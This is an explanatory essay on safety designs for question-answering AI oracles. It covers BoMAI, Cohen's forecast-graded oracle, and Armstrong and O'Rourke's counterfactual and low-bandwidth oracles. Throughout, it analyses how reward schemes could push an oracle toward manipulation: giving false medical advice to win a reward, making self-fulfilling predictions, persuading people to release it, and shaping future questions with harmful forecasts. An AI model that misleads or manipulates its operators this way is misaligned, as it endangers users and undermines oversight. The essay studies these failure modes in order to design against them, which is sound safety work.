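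Suppose BoMAI's reward for the symptoms question arrives the next day and is 1 if the answer matches the hospital's records. BoMAI assigns a 30% probability to an emergency, so an honest "no" has a 70% chance of matching. But it could answer "yes" and advise the operator to tell the doctors that the pain has spread to the left arm. If this would make the doctors record an emergency 80% of the time, "yes" has the higher expected reward, even though it sends a person who is probably healthy to hospital with a false account of their symptoms.

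A more capable agent might find a way to control the records, or the computer that stores its reward. In the similar case of the cancer researcher, a five-year trial gives much better evidence than a first reading of the proposal, but it also lets five years of outside events affect the agent's reward.

Even an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction can have this motive, because announcing a prediction can make it come true. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this among the basic problems with oracles and calls it performativity.

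### Grading the operator's forecast

A later reward would be less dangerous if the agent took for granted that its answer couldn't affect the facts. Cohen's original idea, which he simplified to get BoMAI, built this assumption into the agent. He described it from memory in the 2019 discussion and said he didn't have much confidence in it. It works as follows:

1. The operator asks a question and reads the agent's answer.
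2. The operator gets a prediction task, drawn at random.
3. They make a forecast before leaving the room.
4. Later, people grade the forecast against the facts, and the grade determines the agent's reward.

Cohen's sample tasks were true-or-false statements about whether a chemical would suppress a certain protein's activity, and about half of the terms were made up. He defined a true answer as one that helps a person make accurate predictions. A false answer that sounds right would usually lead to an inaccurate prediction and reduce the agent's reward.

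The agent's world-models predict the facts without access to its answer, so it can't represent a plan to change the facts through what it says. BoMAI's room is supposed to make such plans useless in reality. Another commenter wondered whether an agent might only need to believe that it couldn't influence the outside world, even if it could. Cohen's oracle relies partly on such a belief, though he had concluded that it also needed a box. Its answers could still change the world by accident.

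#### "Most things don't"

Cohen warned that with the obvious scoring rule, the oracle would tell the operator to predict that whatever was being tried would not work, because "Most things don't." If 50 of 1,000 possible treatments work, an operator who always predicts failure is right 95% of the time.

A more informative answer might mark 100 of the treatments, of which 40 work. This would be very valuable to a researcher, since testing 100 treatments at random would find only about five that work. But each marked treatment is still more likely to fail than to work, so the operator's best true-or-false forecast is still "false" every time. Their accuracy stays at 95%, and the agent gets no credit for the better answer.

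The information does affect the score if the operator states a probability and the graders use the squared error. If an event has probability *p* and the operator forecasts *q*, the expected squared error is:

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

This is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the operator does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. In the example, the mean squared errors are:

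- 5% for every treatment: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- 40% for the marked tenth and 1.1% for the rest: 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.011 × 0.989 ≈ 0.034

The answer now reduces the error by more than a quarter. Cohen also expected a better rule to lead to accurate information that people could understand.

If the operator knew nothing beforehand, the dull answer that only 5% of treatments work would still earn most of the reward. Someone who forecasts 50% for every treatment has an error of 0.25. Learning that only 5% work reduces the error to 0.0475, which is about 94% of the total improvement. An agent with enough space would add the list of promising treatments, but one limited to a single sentence would leave it out.

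Squared error also rewards true statements only if the operator responds to them correctly. Suppose a sceptical operator halves every probability the agent gives. If the agent truthfully says that the marked treatments have a 40% chance of working, the operator forecasts 20%. If it says 80%, the operator forecasts the correct 40%, so the agent gets a higher reward for the false figure. The agent has a reason to give the operator accurate beliefs, which is better than a reason to please them, but it may use false statements to do so.

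#### Answers to a different question

Cohen later decided that "oracle" was the wrong word for this design. If asked how to cure cancer, the agent might reply that this didn't matter because the operator knew even less about economics, and then list some economic principles. The prediction tasks are random, so the agent gets the most reward by correcting whatever gap in the operator's knowledge most harms their forecasts.

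For example, suppose 1% of the tasks concern cancer treatments and 10% concern economics. The list of promising treatments reduces the squared error on a cancer task by about 0.0136, which reduces the average over all tasks by about 0.000136. An economics lesson that reduces the squared error on an economics task by 0.02 reduces the average by 0.002, about 15 times as much.

Cohen suggested choosing tasks related to the operator's question. This would help, but someone would have to know which predictions a good answer should improve. That is fairly easy when the operator asks which of 1,000 listed treatments will work, but much harder when the answer has to be an idea that nobody has had yet, because the tasks can't mention it.

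For the symptoms question, a suitable task for the operator would be to forecast whether a doctor would find an emergency. BoMAI would then gain by telling the operator that they are ill. It would gain nothing by prolonging the session, as with the single score for the whole conversation that Dai had suggested. But a frightened operator might leave without making a forecast.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

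In Cohen's oracle, the agent assumes that its answer can't affect the facts. The counterfactual oracle makes this true for every answer that counts towards the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that at least one text would persuade people to release the oracle and that the oracle is clever enough to find it. Their design has these steps:

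1. People ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer before anyone sees it.
3. A random process decides, with a small probability, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the facts, compares them with the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

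The reward is therefore:

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, *F* is the true value, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. If people read the answer, the oracle scores 0 no matter what they believe or do. It can get a nonzero score only after an erasure, when nobody has read the answer and so nobody can have been persuaded by it. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden. Because the oracle doesn't know in advance whether people will read the answer, it gives the same honest prediction when they do.

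*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two worlds, a real one where people read the answer and a hypothetical one where they don't. The reward depends only on the hypothetical world, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one.

#### An accurate forecast of a different world

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company's profit was between 0 and 25. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction.

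For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Once people read this, the company actually earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle scored on its published predictions would do best with a number *x* that makes itself true:

*x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*, so *x* = 10.5

The prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because it had raised the company's profit by 75%. In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The drawback of the design is that people get a forecast of what would happen if they never read it, and have to work out for themselves what difference reading it will make.

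#### The symptoms question with hidden answers

Suppose the operator types in their symptoms and asks how likely it is that a doctor would find an emergency. The oracle thinks the probability is 90%. There is a 1% chance of an erasure, and the reward after one is 1 minus the squared error. The expected rewards are:

- the oracle says 90%: 0.01 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.0091
- the oracle says 0%: 0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.0010

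The honest answer has about nine times the expected reward, however small the chance of an erasure. The oracle gains nothing by keeping the operator in the room, since it has already shut down by the time they read the answer. It also has no reason to frighten a healthy operator, whose opinion of the answer doesn't affect the reward. The design removes both of the incentives that Dai described. The drawback is that the oracle can't ask where the pain is, so the operator has to describe the symptoms properly the first time.

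After an erasure, a doctor still has to examine the operator. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about medical treatments, where the oracle's answer is useful only if people actually test the treatment when they don't see the answer. Suppose operators see a doctor after only 20% of erasures, and the automatic system counts everyone else as healthy. If this operator has a 90% chance of an emergency, the chance that the system records one is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The oracle's answer would be 18%, and the operator might stay at home.

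The wording of the question matters too. Suppose the operator asks about their chance of surviving the night, which is 60% without treatment and 95% with it. If every erasure leads to a medical examination and prompt treatment, the oracle will answer 95%. An operator who is reassured by this and stays at home has only a 60% chance. If nobody gets treatment after an erasure, the oracle will answer 60%, and the operator will probably go to hospital and improve their chances. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about risks want predictions like this, which they can then prevent from coming true. But it would be unethical to leave sick people untreated to get such predictions, so it is safer to ask about the illness.

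### Questions for a counterfactual oracle

A probability is easy to score against a doctor's finding, but a cancer research proposal has no obvious score. Armstrong later offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. Some entrants misunderstood the designs, and Armstrong reminded them that every question needs an automatic way to check the answer.

His example in *Contest*, the announcement of the prize, was choosing a team to fund. The oracle predicts which team will most consistently outperform the others. If nobody sees its answer, the organisers choose two teams at random, fund them for a year and compare their performance. A cancer charity could use the same approach to choose between proposals, though after each erasure it would have to pay for randomly chosen research.

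According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult piece of work themselves. Armstrong found Dai's suggestions of this type the most useful. In the cancer example, if there was an erasure, ten scientists would actually spend a year on the problem, and the oracle's reward would depend on how well it had predicted their report. If there was no erasure, the researcher could read the predicted report immediately. With an erasure rate of 1%, each question would take an average of 0.1 person-years of work instead of 10.

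The prediction would include any mistakes that the scientists would have made. It could save a lot of time, but it wouldn't provide the groundbreaking proposal that Cohen hoped BoMAI might find by knowing more than people do. Someone would also have to program a measure of how similar two reports are, and the oracle would aim to score high on it.

People must also accept that they won't get an answer after an erasure. If they put the same question to a second oracle and read its reply, the first oracle's best prediction is for a world in which they have read that reply. Its answers may then depend on what the second oracle can persuade people to do. The same could happen if a rival company read answers from its own oracle. A sick operator who gets no answer is likely to ask another chatbot, which wouldn't change the diagnosis but could change their chances of surviving.

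Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, avoids erasures by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no", that is very unlikely to contain a dangerous message. People always read the oracle's answer, and they reward the oracle after the facts are known. To choose between research projects, for example, they could fund the one it picks and another chosen at random, then reward it according to how much better its pick did. They could even judge this subjectively, which would suit the cancer researcher better than an automatic test.

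With this design, the answer can still affect the outcome. A project may attract better scientists because an oracle chose it. In the symptoms example, the operator sees a doctor after a "yes" but may never see one after a "no". If designers treat a missing record as proof of good health, "no" will count as correct whenever the operator believes it and stays home. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design for questions where publishing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

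### Whether training would produce such an oracle

An oracle that learns only from erasures learns slowly. At an erasure rate of 1%, it would have to answer about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the oracle uses for planning. Every operator would then get an answer, but the designers could no longer use real erasures to check whether the oracle's picture of that world was accurate.

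In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) explained that, for systems that learn by trial and error, an erasure means that the developers have selected an episode for training. *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* likewise separates training episodes, in which no person reads the answer, from episodes in which people use the answer and the system learns nothing. Dai noted that Christiano had already described the same method, called "counterfactual oversight", as a way to train a system to imitate a person who supervises a larger AI.

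Dai also pointed out that training may not produce the system developers want. They want one that tries to reduce its error only in the current episode, and only if they have selected that episode for training. If the system also cared about its errors in future episodes, it could use the answers people read to make later questions easier. For example, it might publish a forecast that drove an unpredictable company out of business. The automatic scoring wouldn't reveal this, because the harm would come from answers that nobody had scored.

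Opinions on how likely this is changed during the discussion. In November 2019, one participant withdrew an argument about a theoretical learning algorithm because it didn't seem to apply to common practical ones. BoMAI doesn't have this particular problem, because its formula specifies exactly which rewards it maximises, but nobody can run BoMAI.
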